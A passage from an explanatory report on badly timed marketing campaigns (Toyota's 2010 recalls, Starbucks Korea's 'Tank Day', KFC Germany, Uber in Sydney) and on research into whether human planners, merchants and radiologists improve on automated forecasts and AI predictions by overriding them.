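The New York Times' *With Toyota in Trouble, Rivals Gain* (2010) reported that Honda asked its dealers not to take a "predatory stance" and that Volkswagen executives also criticised the discounts. Honda also had a commercial worry, because its spokesman did not know whether it would gain Toyota's customers or suffer because it was also Japanese.

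General Motors and Ford kept fairly quiet about their discounts. General Motors did not advertise its offer nationally, and the head of its North American business, Mark Reuss, avoided mentioning it in a television interview even though the interviewer asked repeatedly about the recalls. He told WardsAuto (2010) that the recalls were bad for the industry. A Hyundai dealer near Dallas decided not to advertise the discount because he would not want another dealer to do that to him. But at least twelve dealerships advertised discounts for Toyota owners in one Sunday's *Detroit Free Press*. The companies seem to have thought it acceptable to make the offer but risky to be seen promoting it.

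General Motors had a further reason to be careful. Toyota had designed its Pontiac Vibe, which had the same accelerator pedal as the Toyota Matrix. General Motors counted about 99,000 Vibes in the recalls in a message to dealers, *Toyota Safety Recalls* (2010). It stopped delivering them on 27 January, according to a second message, *10018* (2010). Its offer to Toyota owners began that same Wednesday, so General Motors was inviting people to give up their Toyotas for one of its cars on the day it withdrew one of its own over the same pedal. Its marketing chief, Susan Docherty, nevertheless presented the offer as a way to give customers "peace of mind".

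The table doesn't show whether the offers worked. Honda made no offer and grew slightly faster than General Motors and Hyundai, which both made one. Nissan's sales rose by 29 per cent, so being Japanese did not prevent a company from growing, despite what people were writing about it online. The comparison month, February 2009, was one of the worst of a deep recession, so almost any company's sales would have looked good beside it. Sales to rental firms and other fleets, which have little to do with an offer to Toyota owners, more than doubled at General Motors and rose by 74 per cent at Ford. Ford's sales analyst said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota recalls hurt its sales, but Ford and others gain* that the company's increase "was not a Toyota thing".

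There is better evidence that customers were ready to leave Toyota. The research firm Kelley Blue Book surveyed 406 car shoppers before the recall and 285 after it, and the NZ Herald reported that 27 per cent of those who had been considering a Toyota no longer were. A Ford dealer near Los Angeles told The New York Times that 15 per cent more people were visiting his showroom, but that only seven had used the offer by then.

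The opportunity was also short. In early March, Toyota announced what it called the most far-reaching discounts in its history, including interest-free loans for five years. Its sales that month were 41 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota rebounds from recall-induced sales slump, as does its Prius*. A competitor that spent February preparing a campaign would have launched it when Toyota was offering these discounts and its sales were recovering.

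### What a professional would ask before the launch

People decided whether to advertise in all of these cases. The furniture chain, whose model recommends a campaign during a rival's recall, only illustrates how an AI system could get this decision wrong. What the marketing director should do about the sofa beds depends on a few questions, and the model could answer some of them if the chain gave it the right tools.

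**Do we share the supplier or the defect?** This question comes first because a shared defect means the chain may have to recall its own sofa beds. Someone in purchasing may know at once where the frames come from. A predictive model trained on sales lacks this information. A language model with a search tool could read public recall notices and compare them with the chain's supplier list, if it had access to one. It would often fail to identify the rival's supplier, since firms do not always say who makes their products. Cleeren and colleagues note that retailers and manufacturers are very secretive about who makes store brands.

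A link may do no harm for a while if customers do not know about it. *Categories as Bulkheads*, a study of Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions scandal, found that the damage did not spread through the whole Volkswagen Group because buyers did not see which brands belonged to it. The director should not rely on this, because a campaign aimed at the rival's customers gives journalists a good reason to ask who made the chain's own frames.

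**Has anyone been hurt?** Unlike a sales model, a language model with search can usually find reported injuries. But early reports are incomplete, which is a problem for both the language model and the director. General Motors had received no complaints of unintended acceleration in the Vibe before the recalls. By 4 February, two weeks after the first recall, it had several, with some possible property damage but no reported injuries. The research gives little guidance on how much injuries matter for a rival's campaign. Cleeren and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply when people have died, and in that case the director has reasons unrelated to sales to hold back.

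**Does the message seem to exploit the recall?** A language model given both the advertisement and the news could point out that "the sofa bed that never lets you down" will sound like a comment on the rival's collapsing frames. Without the news, it would probably treat it as an ordinary slogan. General Motors was already running a campaign called "May the Best Car Win" when Toyota's troubles began, and the name took on a new meaning. Predicting whether people will mind is harder. The director can check whether the rival has accepted blame and whether her campaign is about price or quality, both of which made a difference in the studies, but neither she nor the model has much practice at forecasting public anger.

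**Did we plan the launch before the news?** A model could easily find the answer if the chain gave it access to the marketing calendar. An early date is only a partial defence. During the Super Bowl in February 2010, Hyundai ran an advertisement about its ten-year warranty that it had made before the recalls, but viewers had no way to know that. An early date helps the director explain herself if someone complains, but it also means that she chose the message, the budget and the day before she knew about the recall, so she should treat the old plan as a reason to look at the campaign again.

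## How have campaigns gone out on the wrong day?

On 15 April 2026, the online sales team at Starbucks Korea decided to call a promotion for steel tumblers "Tank Day" and hold it on 18 May. On that date in 1980, an uprising began in the city of Gwangju, and South Korea's military government put it down with troops and tanks. Nobody at the company objected in the 33 days before the launch. The company cancelled the promotion within hours of launching it, but people across the country had already seen it.

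Companies usually publish little more than an apology after a marketing timing error. In this case, the company also announced the findings of an internal inquiry, so outsiders can trace how the campaign moved through the company. Employees told the inquiry that they had asked AI for ideas, but it is unclear whether that made any difference.

### The date and the slogan

General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup in late 1979. When people in Gwangju rose against military rule the following May, the government sent soldiers, tanks and helicopters (Kim, 2026, *Starbucks Korea called a tumbler 'SS Tank' on a military anniversary*). Officially, 165 civilians were killed, 65 went missing and 376 later died of their injuries, but many people believe the true toll was higher (Malay Mail, 2026).

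The campaign also had a slogan, "Tak on the desk!" *Tak* is an everyday Korean word for a thump, here the sound of a tumbler landing on a table. In 1987, police tortured a student activist, Park Jong-chol, to death and claimed that he had collapsed when an investigator hit the desk with a "tak". Mass protests against Chun's dictatorship later that year forced him to accept direct presidential elections.

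Breen (2026) argues in a newspaper column, *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, that the tumbler's name would have been harmless by itself, but the date made it worse and the slogan convinced people that the mockery was deliberate. If he is right, an approver who checked each element separately could have passed all of them, because Tank is the name of the product, *tak* is an ordinary word, and 18 May was a Monday.

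### How the campaign passed seven approvers

Emart, a retailer in the Shinsegae Group, owns most of Starbucks Korea, and Shinsegae's audit team ran the inquiry. It covered 15 people, including executives, the staff who did the work and those who approved it. Inside Retail gives the fullest account of the findings.

The team chose a Monday because online sales were stronger on weekdays. It featured the Tank that day because that tumbler had the best stock and revenue projections of the three in the promotion. A predictive model might well have recommended the same plan for the same reasons, but neither reason required 18 May. The uprising lasted until 27 May, so a one-day delay would not have helped much. Moving the promotion to a weekday in June would have cost the company very little, since steel tumblers don't spoil.

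On 8 May, ten days before the launch, the team added the slogan without reporting it to management. The team leader, the manager, the division head and the chief executive signed the proposal itself. Seven people took part in the approval, and some signed routinely without opening the email attachment that contained the design. The team also skipped the legal review that earlier campaigns had gone through, to save time.

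The published accounts do not date each signature, so it is unclear how much a more careful approver would have seen. The team added the slogan late and kept it to themselves, so the attachment may not have included it. But the name and the date had been fixed since April, and together they were reason enough to object. Signing a file without reading it is a clear case of deference, which researchers have found has causes besides laziness.

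South Koreans commemorate the uprising every year on 18 May, so almost any adult in the building could have supplied the missing fact. A Shinsegae executive pointed out that two of the five team members were in their early twenties and three in their late thirties, and said that their understanding of history might fall short of what society expects. None of them was old enough to remember 1980 or 1987. Their ages may explain how the idea arose, but they hardly explain why seven approvers let it through.

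### What the employees said about AI

The executive also told reporters on 26 May that staff had asked AI for suggestions, had never thought of the anniversary, and had noticed the problem only after the public reacted. It was unclear whether the team had used any of the suggestions, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. Neither Malay Mail nor Inside Retail reports which system the staff used, what they asked it or how it answered.

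The statement is also second-hand, and it comes from people who had good reason to offer an innocent explanation. Three of the five refused to hand over their phones, citing privacy. 구 (2026) reported in *'탱크데이' 누가 기획했나…경찰, 스타벅스 본사 압수수색* that the auditors also could not recover the earliest messages on the company's chat system because the retention period had passed.

Several explanations fit this evidence. An AI system may have proposed the slogan, and the staff may have used it without seeing what it meant. The staff may have written it themselves after asking for ideas about something else. Or somebody may have put it in as a joke, knowing what it meant. In that case, the campaign would still be a good example of failed review, but not of missing knowledge.

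Commentators have been quicker to blame the technology. Inside Retail writes that a tool for producing rhyming copy lacks the information to connect "tank" with 18 May. That is doubtful for a current language model, whose training text almost certainly includes many accounts of the uprising. If AI did write the slogan, a more likely explanation is that nobody gave it the launch date. This leaves open whether it would have caught the problem if someone had shown it the finished campaign. Breen treats AI's role as unproven but worries that companies are starting to hand over judgement as well as drafting. He ends with a paragraph, which he says ChatGPT wrote, on why a machine can never have real wisdom.

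Police began investigating in May, after complaints from relatives of the Gwangju victims and others. Prosecutors turned back a first request for a search warrant in June, and that month officers questioned the head of Shinsegae's audit team about his inquiry, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae official questioned over Starbucks Korea's 'Tank Day' promotion* (2026). On 5 August police searched the company's headquarters. They had found shortcomings in the internal inquiry and wanted to know whether anyone had planned the promotion as an insult, The Korea Times' *Police raid Starbucks Korea over controversial promotional event* (2026) reported. The company's auditors had found no evidence of intent, but they could not rule it out without the phones and the early messages.

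### What it cost

Shinsegae dismissed the chief executive of Starbucks Korea, Son Jung-hyun, and Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin, apologised twice within a week. Jung (2026) reported in *Starbucks HQ apologizes over 'Tank Day' controversy* that the American headquarters had apologised in writing to the May 18 Foundation. The defence ministry suspended a project through which the chain had supplied drinks to soldiers, and the interior minister said government events would no longer use the chain's products. People posted videos of themselves smashing Starbucks mugs.

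Customers' weekly payments also fell by 26.3 per cent, or 8.47 billion won, in the first week. 메트로신문's *스타벅스, '탱크데이' 후 2주 새 매출 100억 증발* (2026) reports that card payments fell again the following week, from 23.69 billion won to an estimated 21.46 billion. That left spending about a third below its level before the campaign. Starbucks Korea could see the harm in its payment data within days, whereas the furniture chain might need a year to notice that a tactless sale had driven customers away.

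The recovery was slow. The new chief executive, Shin Dong-woo, gave the monthly figures at a press event in November, which 구 (2026), in *적자 고리 끊는다…신동우 스타벅스 대표 "4분기 턴어라운드"*, reported:

| Month in 2026 | Sales compared with the same month in 2025 |
|---|---|
| June | −28% |
| July | −21% |
| August | −15% |
| September | −8% |

The company's third-quarter sales fell by about 16 per cent even though it had 143 more shops than a year earlier, according to 이데일리's *매장 늘었는데 매출은 '뚝'…스타벅스, 연말 고객 돌아올까* (2026).

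Starbucks Korea made an operating loss of 25.1 billion won in June. Prokerala's *Starbucks Coffee Korea operator Emart's Q3 net plunges 99.8 pc* (2026) puts the loss for July to September at 45.3 billion, bringing the four-month total to about 70 billion won, or 53 million US dollars. 홍 (2026), in *'탱크데이'에 발목 잡힌 스타벅스, 진출 27년 만에 첫 분기 적자*, reported that the second quarter was the chain's first quarterly loss since it came to the country in 1999. Shin promised a return to profit in the fourth quarter, but a week later 남 (2026), in *'26년 흑자 신화' 깨지나…스타벅스, 첫 연간 적자 위기*, described the company as at risk of its first annual loss since 2000.

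Customers who stayed away caused only part of these losses. The company also cancelled its summer gift promotion, which normally brings in a lot of business, postponed new products, threw away ingredients and paid for free drinks. 선 (2026) reported in *스타벅스 '탱크데이' 보상쿠폰···10명 중 4명만 썼다* that the company sent coupons to 15.98 million members, who used 39.2 per cent of the drink coupons. In June it refunded 76 billion won in two weeks to holders of its prepaid cards. This money belonged to the customers, so refunding it was not the same kind of loss, but people who ask for their balance back are probably not planning to buy coffee there soon.

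### The rules that followed

In June the company announced new marketing rules, which 헤럴드경제, a Seoul business newspaper, described in detail. Until then, the company's reviews had focused on legal compliance and brand fit, so the legal review that the team skipped might also have missed the anniversary. Most of the new rules address a specific failure.

| What went wrong | What the company changed |
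|---|---|
| Nobody connected the name with the date | Staff must complete a "social sensitivity" checklist from the planning stage, covering anniversaries, disasters and military matters among other subjects |
| Approvers signed without opening the attachment | Requests for approval follow a standard format that shows the timing and main message at a glance |
| The team skipped a review to save time | The schedule must leave enough time for review |
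| The slogan never reached management | The heads of the relevant departments, including legal and quality, review the campaign with the team as a final step |

The company also promised to record reviewers' comments and who gave final approval. By November it had set up a unit within its audit team to check content, and reviewers were examining online promotions individually instead of approving them in bundles as before.

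The standard format is perhaps the most useful of these changes, because it does not require anyone to be more diligent. An approver who never opens attachments would still have seen "Tank Day" next to "18 May". A checklist question about anniversaries works only if the person answering it knows the date or looks it up, and a final review protects the company only if nobody edits the campaign afterwards.

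The company also closed all its shops at 3 p.m. on 22 June so that staff could watch a lesson on history and social sensitivity. The closure was a public sign of regret and the first of its kind since 1999, but the baristas had not chosen the campaign's date.

### An automated message and an automated price

Companies made errors of this kind before they had generative AI. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, KFC's German app sent users a notification about the anniversary of the 1938 pogrom, when Nazis murdered Jews and burned synagogues across the country. The notification invited them to treat themselves to crispy chicken with soft cheese. KFC apologized about an hour later.

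KFC said that it created messages with a semi-automated process linked to a calendar of national observances, and that staff had not properly followed its internal review. The software therefore had the date, which nobody at Starbucks Korea seems to have looked up. But it had no information that this was a day of mourning, and it treated the date like any other occasion to promote food.

Almost anyone in Germany could have supplied that fact. The obvious time to use it was the review before sending, but whoever connected the calendar to the message system could have used it earlier by marking the days when the app should send nothing. Likewise, if the furniture chain added anniversaries to its sales data, it would have to distinguish the anniversary of the fire from that of the town's founding.

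Uber's error in Sydney was to raise fares during a hostage crisis. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café in the city centre. Demand for cars rose as other people tried to leave the area, and Uber's software raised fares to as much as four times the normal level. This surge pricing is meant to attract more drivers when there are too few. The software measured the demand correctly but had no information about its cause.

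Uber's local staff did know about the events in the city centre. They mentioned them in a Twitter message explaining that higher fares would encourage more drivers to come. The people who could override the price had the information the algorithm lacked, and at first they used it to defend the algorithm. After an outcry, Uber offered free rides out of the centre and refunded passengers who had already paid, while drivers continued to earn the higher rate. Uber later wrote that it had been wrong not to stop the surge at once.

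The staff's argument had some merit, since people fleeing a siege do need more drivers. But the free rides kept the incentive for drivers without charging passengers, and Uber could have offered them from the start. Five months earlier, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit surge prices during emergencies. Local staff in Sydney needed a rule for when to switch the surge off, so that they did not have to work out a policy during a siege.

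### When people stopped in time

Shortly after half past twelve on 8 September 2022, Buckingham Palace announced that Queen Elizabeth II's doctors were concerned about her health. It announced her death six hours later. Many British companies stopped their scheduled emails and social media posts. ITV dropped advertisements from its coverage that evening, and digital billboard owners replaced theirs with portraits of the Queen.

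Everyone who used the scheduling software knew the news, but the software did not have it. Only a check at the last step before publication, when someone could still pause the queue, could have caught the problem. A manager who approved a cheerful email on 1 September had made no mistake, because the news came later. By contrast, the team could have caught the Gwangju conflict earlier, because the anniversary was already on the calendar when they first met.

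It was also an easy case. Companies had six hours' warning, they had known for years that this day would come, and they could pause the whole queue without predicting which advertisement would offend. Smaller events are much harder to handle. If a coach crashes near one of the furniture chain's shops, the marketing director has to decide whether the crash is serious enough to stop anything, and in which towns.

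Some organisations overreacted. The holiday company Center Parcs told guests that they would have to leave its villages for the day of the funeral, then backed down when they complained. British Cycling advised people not to ride their bicycles during the service, and later apologised. Both had thought hard about the date but still misjudged the public. Most of the paused campaigns were probably for products like insurance, and people might have ignored them if they had run.

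### Why famous failures cannot show how often review works

The pauses of September 2022 are on record because the whole country was watching, but an ordinary catch leaves no record. Someone in a meeting says "not on the 18th", the team moves the campaign to June, and a week later even the people in the room have forgotten about it. The public usually hears about only one of the four possible outcomes of a review.

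| | The campaign would do harm | The campaign would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer stops it** | Usually no public record | Usually no public record |
| **Reviewer lets it run** | News reports, if people notice | Ordinary sales figures |

Suppose that newspapers report three badly timed campaigns in a year. If reviewers never catch anything, companies planned three such campaigns. If reviewers catch 99 per cent of them, companies planned 300 and stopped 297. The news coverage is the same in both cases, so the scandals are no evidence that human review is useless. A year without scandals does not prove that review works either, because there may have been nothing to catch.

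Public cases also provide little evidence about false alarms. To find out how often an override is justified, a researcher would need to know about every campaign that reviewers stopped, including the harmless ones. Firms seldom know that a campaign they cancelled would have been harmless, and they have no reason to announce it if they do.

Some approvers at Starbucks Korea did not open the attachment for Tank Day, but this case alone cannot show how much difference reading attachments usually makes. Investigators looked at the approval only because the campaign failed. If approvers left half of all attachments unopened, including those for campaigns that nobody complained about, then some would probably have been unopened before this campaign too, whether or not that contributed to its failure. There is still reason to think that reading the file would have helped, because the name and the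 date were already settled.

These cases show that seven people can approve a campaign without any of them raising a fact that almost everyone in the country knows, and that staff who have the fact in front of them can still defend the wrong decision. To calculate rates, researchers need records from ordinary weeks. Starbucks Korea has promised to keep reviewers' comments, which could eventually provide some of these records if the company counts the campaigns that passed without objection as well as those that reviewers changed.

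## Do planners improve sales forecasts by overriding them?

Unlike marketing departments, companies that forecast sales have records from ordinary weeks. When a planner changes a forecast, the company can later compare actual sales with both the planner's figure and the software's.

In many companies, software forecasts the sales of every product at the start of each week or month, commonly by exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives more weight to recent ones. This average contains no information about a promotion next week, a strike at a port or a customer who has just left, so a planner raises or lowers some of the figures, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. The company uses the result to decide how much to make or order. Hewage (2025), in *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail*, reports that retailers still use simple methods of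 this kind, often with manual adjustments for promotions. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, combined four surveys of forecasting practice, in which statistical methods alone accounted for 28 per cent of responses.

### A helpful override and a harmful one

Suppose the furniture chain's software forecasts sales of 400 dining chairs and 400 armchairs next month. The planner knows that a hotel group that bought about 100 dining chairs a month has gone out of business, so she cuts that forecast to 310. She raises the armchair forecast to 460 because everyone in marketing is excited about a new advertisement.

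| | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chairs | 400 | 310 | 300 | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Armchairs | 400 | 460 | 390 | 2.6% | 17.9% |

Each error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The average of these errors, called the *mean absolute percentage error*, falls from 17.9 to 10.6 per cent here. The planner's two overrides therefore improved accuracy overall, even though one of them made a forecast worse.

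Companies call the improvement from overriding a forecast *forecast value added*, and it can be negative. In an example in *FVA A Reality Check* (2013), the software's forecast has an error of 40 per cent and the final forecast has an error of 42 per cent, so the company would have done better to use the software's forecast unchanged.

An override in the wrong direction always increases the error. One in the right direction reduces it only if the override is less than twice the correction needed. If the chain had sold 440 armchairs, the planner's extra 60 would have been too many but would still have cut the error from 40 chairs to 20. An override can't change the error by more than its own size, so moving a forecast from 400 to 404 makes little difference.

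### What happened at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Planners' overrides improved average accuracy at three of them. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft of the study, the working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

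| Company | Forecasts | Share that planners adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 monthly | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 monthly | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 monthly | 61% |
| Retailer | 55,740 weekly | 8% and 14% in two product groups |

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they could not have looked closely at most of them.

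For each forecast, the researchers compared the software's figure, the final figure and actual sales. They removed the most extreme 2 per cent of errors before taking the mean, and also calculated the median, which a few very large errors hardly affect. The first three companies, all manufacturers, had similar results.

| | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
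|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When the manufacturers' planners raised one, the median error fell slightly but the mean rose by more than ten points, because a few of the raised forecasts had very large errors. A company that can absorb an occasional large surplus of unsold goods might still want those overrides, but other companies have reason to be wary of them.

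The manufacturers' overrides, raised and lowered forecasts combined, cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased this gain to more than 20 points, but that figure seems to be an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

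The retailer's planners look much worse than they probably were. They often raised a figure from, say, 500 to 550 to have enough stock for all but the most extreme demand. They called the result a forecast, but it was a decision about how much to stock, so comparing it with actual sales does not test their knowledge of demand. But they had never worked out what risk of empty shelves was acceptable, and other managers could easily have mistaken the 550 for expected sales.

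The retailer's software was also poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate. Among the forecasts that planners lowered, this method had a mean error of 24.5 per cent, against 40.9 for the software and 28.5 for the planners. The planners may therefore have improved these forecasts by correcting a bad model, without needing to know anything about the context. The evidence that planners knew something useful is stronger for the manufacturers. When their planners lowered a forecast, the mean error was 26.6 per cent, while repeating last month's sales would have given 41.4.

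Percentage errors make raised forecasts look worse than they are. If a planner forecasts 100 sofas and the chain sells 20, her error is 400 per cent. If she forecasts 20 and it sells 100, her error is only 80 per cent, although she is wrong by 80 sofas both times. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) argue in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures are generally unsuited to judging planners' overrides. Lowered forecasts may also look more accurate than they are, because a shop that orders less because of a low forecast and then sells out will record low sales.

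### Why large overrides do better than small ones

Counting how often planners moved a forecast in the right direction avoids the problem with percentages. Fildes and colleagues split the overrides into large and small at the median size for each company and direction. For the manufacturers, an upward override counted as large if it raised the forecast by more than about 20 per cent.

| Right direction | Manufacturers | Retailer |
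|---|---|---|
| Small raise | 55% | 36% |
| Large raise | 74% | 61% |
| Small cut | 63% | 77% |
| Large cut | 79% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin explain the difference by the risk to the planner. Senior managers may notice a large change that goes wrong, so a planner usually makes one only if she has a solid reason, such as the loss of the hotel group. She may make a small change in case a rumour is true, or to show that she has done her job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts, then get tired and approve the rest with little scrutiny.

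Planners also make small overrides because they read meaning into chance. Sales graphs go up and down at random, and people are good at finding explanations afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story from the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported. US government bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

The figures in the table limit how much a small raise can achieve. Suppose a planner raises many forecasts by 10 per cent and is right about the direction 55 per cent of the time. When she is right, the error falls by at most 10 per cent of the forecast, and when she is wrong, it rises by exactly that much. The average gain is at most

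0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 per cent of the forecast.

If a planner raises forecasts by 40 per cent and is right to do so 74 per cent of the time, her gain would be at most 19.2 per cent. Her actual gain would be smaller because some raises go too far. At the manufacturers, 32 per cent of raises were in the right direction but too large.

The evidence does not support forbidding small overrides. Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of cancelling the smaller half of overrides, using later forecasts set aside for the test. Among lowered forecasts, the manufacturers' mean error would have risen from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent and the retailer's from 23.6 to 27.0 per cent. Many of the small cuts were in the right direction, but too small. Among raised forecasts, the rule did little good because large mistakes caused most of the damage.

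The idea that large overrides rest on better information is also only an inference. Planners at three of the companies could record their reasons in the software, but they did so too patchily to explain their own past changes from the notes. The researchers therefore could not separate overrides based on a known event from those based on a hunch from looking at a graph.

### Optimism, or fear of empty shelves

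More than a third of the manufacturers' upward overrides were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales were lower than the software had forecast. Fildes and colleagues tested whether the planners had foreseen real increases that came a month late. If so, their upward overrides the following month should have been right, but 43.3 per cent of those made just after a wrong-direction override were also in the wrong direction.

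They attribute this to optimism. A planner who estimates the effect of a promotion hears about it from the colleagues who designed it and want it to succeed. When the news is bad, nobody has a reason to exaggerate it, so her estimate is more realistic.

Some of this apparent optimism may be caution. A *service level* is a company's target for how often its stock should cover demand. Forecasters are supposed to ignore it, because the company allows for it later, when deciding how much to order. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 313 people, more than 85 per cent of them experienced forecasters. They compared a target of 98.5 per cent with one of 85 per cent, which is low for the grocery trade. During promotions, people were more likely to forecast too much when the target was high. In an older survey the paper cites,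 63.9 per cent of forecasters thought forecasting too little was more costly than forecasting too much. If they are right, a high figure may be good for the business even when it is a bad forecast, but the company may allow for the same risk twice.

In the most recent large study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raised forecasts again did worse, while lowered ones usually helped, especially when the change was large. But there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. Some successful cuts may therefore have corrected forecasts that were plainly too high, rather than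 reflecting private information.

### Which facts about a promotion planners use

Promotions are the most common reason for an override, and laboratory experiments can show how people use facts about them. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal told management students that promotions raised sales by 50 per cent on average. Each student then forecast the effect of promotions on 12 products. The screen showed past sales, including one earlier promotion, and up to four reasons to expect an unusually good or bad result, such as the company spending double the usual amount or failing to sign a celebrity.

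The reasons had no effect on the simulated sales, and the result of a single earlier promotion adds little information when the average of many is known. The best answer was therefore about 50 per cent every time. The median answer among the 112 students in the analysis was 30 per cent. Students gave higher forecasts when the previous result was high and when good reasons outnumbered bad ones. Offering rewards for accuracy made no significant difference.

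The researchers repeated the experiment in a simpler form with 30 executives. Some saw an earlier promotion but no reasons, and the promotion strongly influenced their forecasts. The others saw no earlier promotion. When they saw no reasons either, they forecast an average increase of 52 per cent, close to the right answer, although their median forecast was only 43 per cent. Their forecasts, too, rose and fell with the balance of reasons.

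In a real company a doubled budget probably would increase sales, so the students may have been wrong only because of how the researchers designed the task. Fildes and colleagues reply that the students were given no figures for how much such a budget adds. The average of 50 per cent may also include past promotions with large budgets or celebrities, in which case adding more for them would count their effect twice. The reply has some force, because a planner who has to enter a number needs to know how much sales will change. Knowing only whether they will rise or fall may be enough to question a launch.

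Sroginis added a comparison that is important for anyone choosing software. She gave some students a forecast that left out the coming promotion, and others one that already included it. All of them also saw comments from colleagues. The 88 students who finished did very different things to the error:

| What the software's forecast included | Change in error after students' overrides |
|---|---|
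| No promotion effect | −31% |
| No promotion effect, and some comments were informative | −47% |
| The promotion effect | +25% |
| The promotion effect, and some comments were informative | +8% (not statistically significant) |

When the forecast left out the promotion, students raised it too little, but this was still better than leaving it unchanged. When the forecast included the promotion, they changed 70 to 83 per cent of the forecasts and on average made them worse. They treated the promotion as missing from the forecast, even though the instructions had told them whether it was included. A planner could easily make the same mistake from habit after their company installs better software.

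The students were poor at telling useful comments from empty ones. In the versions with informative comments, good news about the campaign meant that sales would rise by a further 25 per cent, but students added only about 6 per cent. They responded more to enthusiasm that had no predictive value, such as a report that the sales team had promised the bosses a huge boost. They ignored the explanations of why earlier promotions had succeeded or failed. In the published version, Sroginis and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the last promotion's result and the forecast they are shown.

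In these experiments, people raised forecasts by too little, whereas the manufacturers' planners often raised them by too much. This may be because the students in the experiments had no sales department to please and could not lose their jobs if a product ran out of stock.

Sroginis also studied the retailer from the four-company research after it had moved to software that accounted for promotions. Over 24 weeks in six shops, 69 per cent of the planners' cuts and 55 per cent of their raises improved the forecast. She had to reconstruct the software's original figures, so these percentages are approximate. The typical cut reduced the error by a quarter and the typical raise by only 4 per cent, and a minority of very bad overrides again made the average result worse. Large changes were not always well informed, since raises of between 76 and 100 per cent made the forecast worse more often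 than better.

### Overrides that cost or earn money

A more accurate forecast is useful to a company only if it leads to a better decision. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured profit directly. They worked with a car parts retailer that used an automated tool for stock decisions, such as which parts to drop. The retailer's merchants might have information that the tool lacked, so the experiment tested how letting them override it affected profit.

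Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, but the result depended on how long a part had been on the market. The merchants did better than the tool when sales of a part were still growing, and worse when sales had levelled off or were declining.

This pattern fits what a model can learn from past records. A part for a recent car has a short sales history, and few of those cars are old enough to need repairs. A merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road has good reason to expect more sales than the records suggest. For an old part, the tool has years of data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give up a product that used to sell well. Kesavan and Kushwaha's result would support letting merchants override the tool only for growing products, which the company could identify from its own sales data. It gives less support to a general rule that experienced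 staff should make the final decision.

Pricing gives managers similar powers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms set the prices of the vast majority of products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, while managers monitor them and can step in. At the metals retailer discussed earlier, simulated profits were highest when only the complex and unusual quotes went to a person. People who choose for themselves may not pick those cases. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) combines laboratory experiments with a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, which let store managers set prices. Given a list of products, participants concentrated on the expensive ones. Mistakes on expensive products cost more, but a high price doesn't mean the manager knows anything special about the product.

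Some overrides need no private information. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, recalls two failures of software that set prices by tracking competitors. One produced a textbook priced at $23 million. The other put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them. An experiment that runs for a few months in ordinary conditions captures the benefit of catching such errors only if the software happens to fail during the test. The 5.77 per cent is therefore a fair measure of what the merchants' routine overrides cost, but a company deciding whether to remove the override button should also consider how much it could lose if the software failed badly and nobody could override it.

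## Do doctors and judges use their extra information well?

Sales records seldom show what a planner knew when she changed a forecast, but in an experiment researchers can give some doctors a patient's history, withhold it from others and compare the results. They can do something similar with bail decisions, because most of what the judge knows is on file. In these studies, patient histories made doctors more accurate, and a few judges did better than the algorithm they overrode. But most people did a poor job of combining their own information with the algorithm's output.

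### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from old chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

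The patient's history is private information for the radiologist, because the AI worked from the image alone. A pale patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pneumonia is more likely, and if they do not, the radiologist has more reason to worry about cancer.

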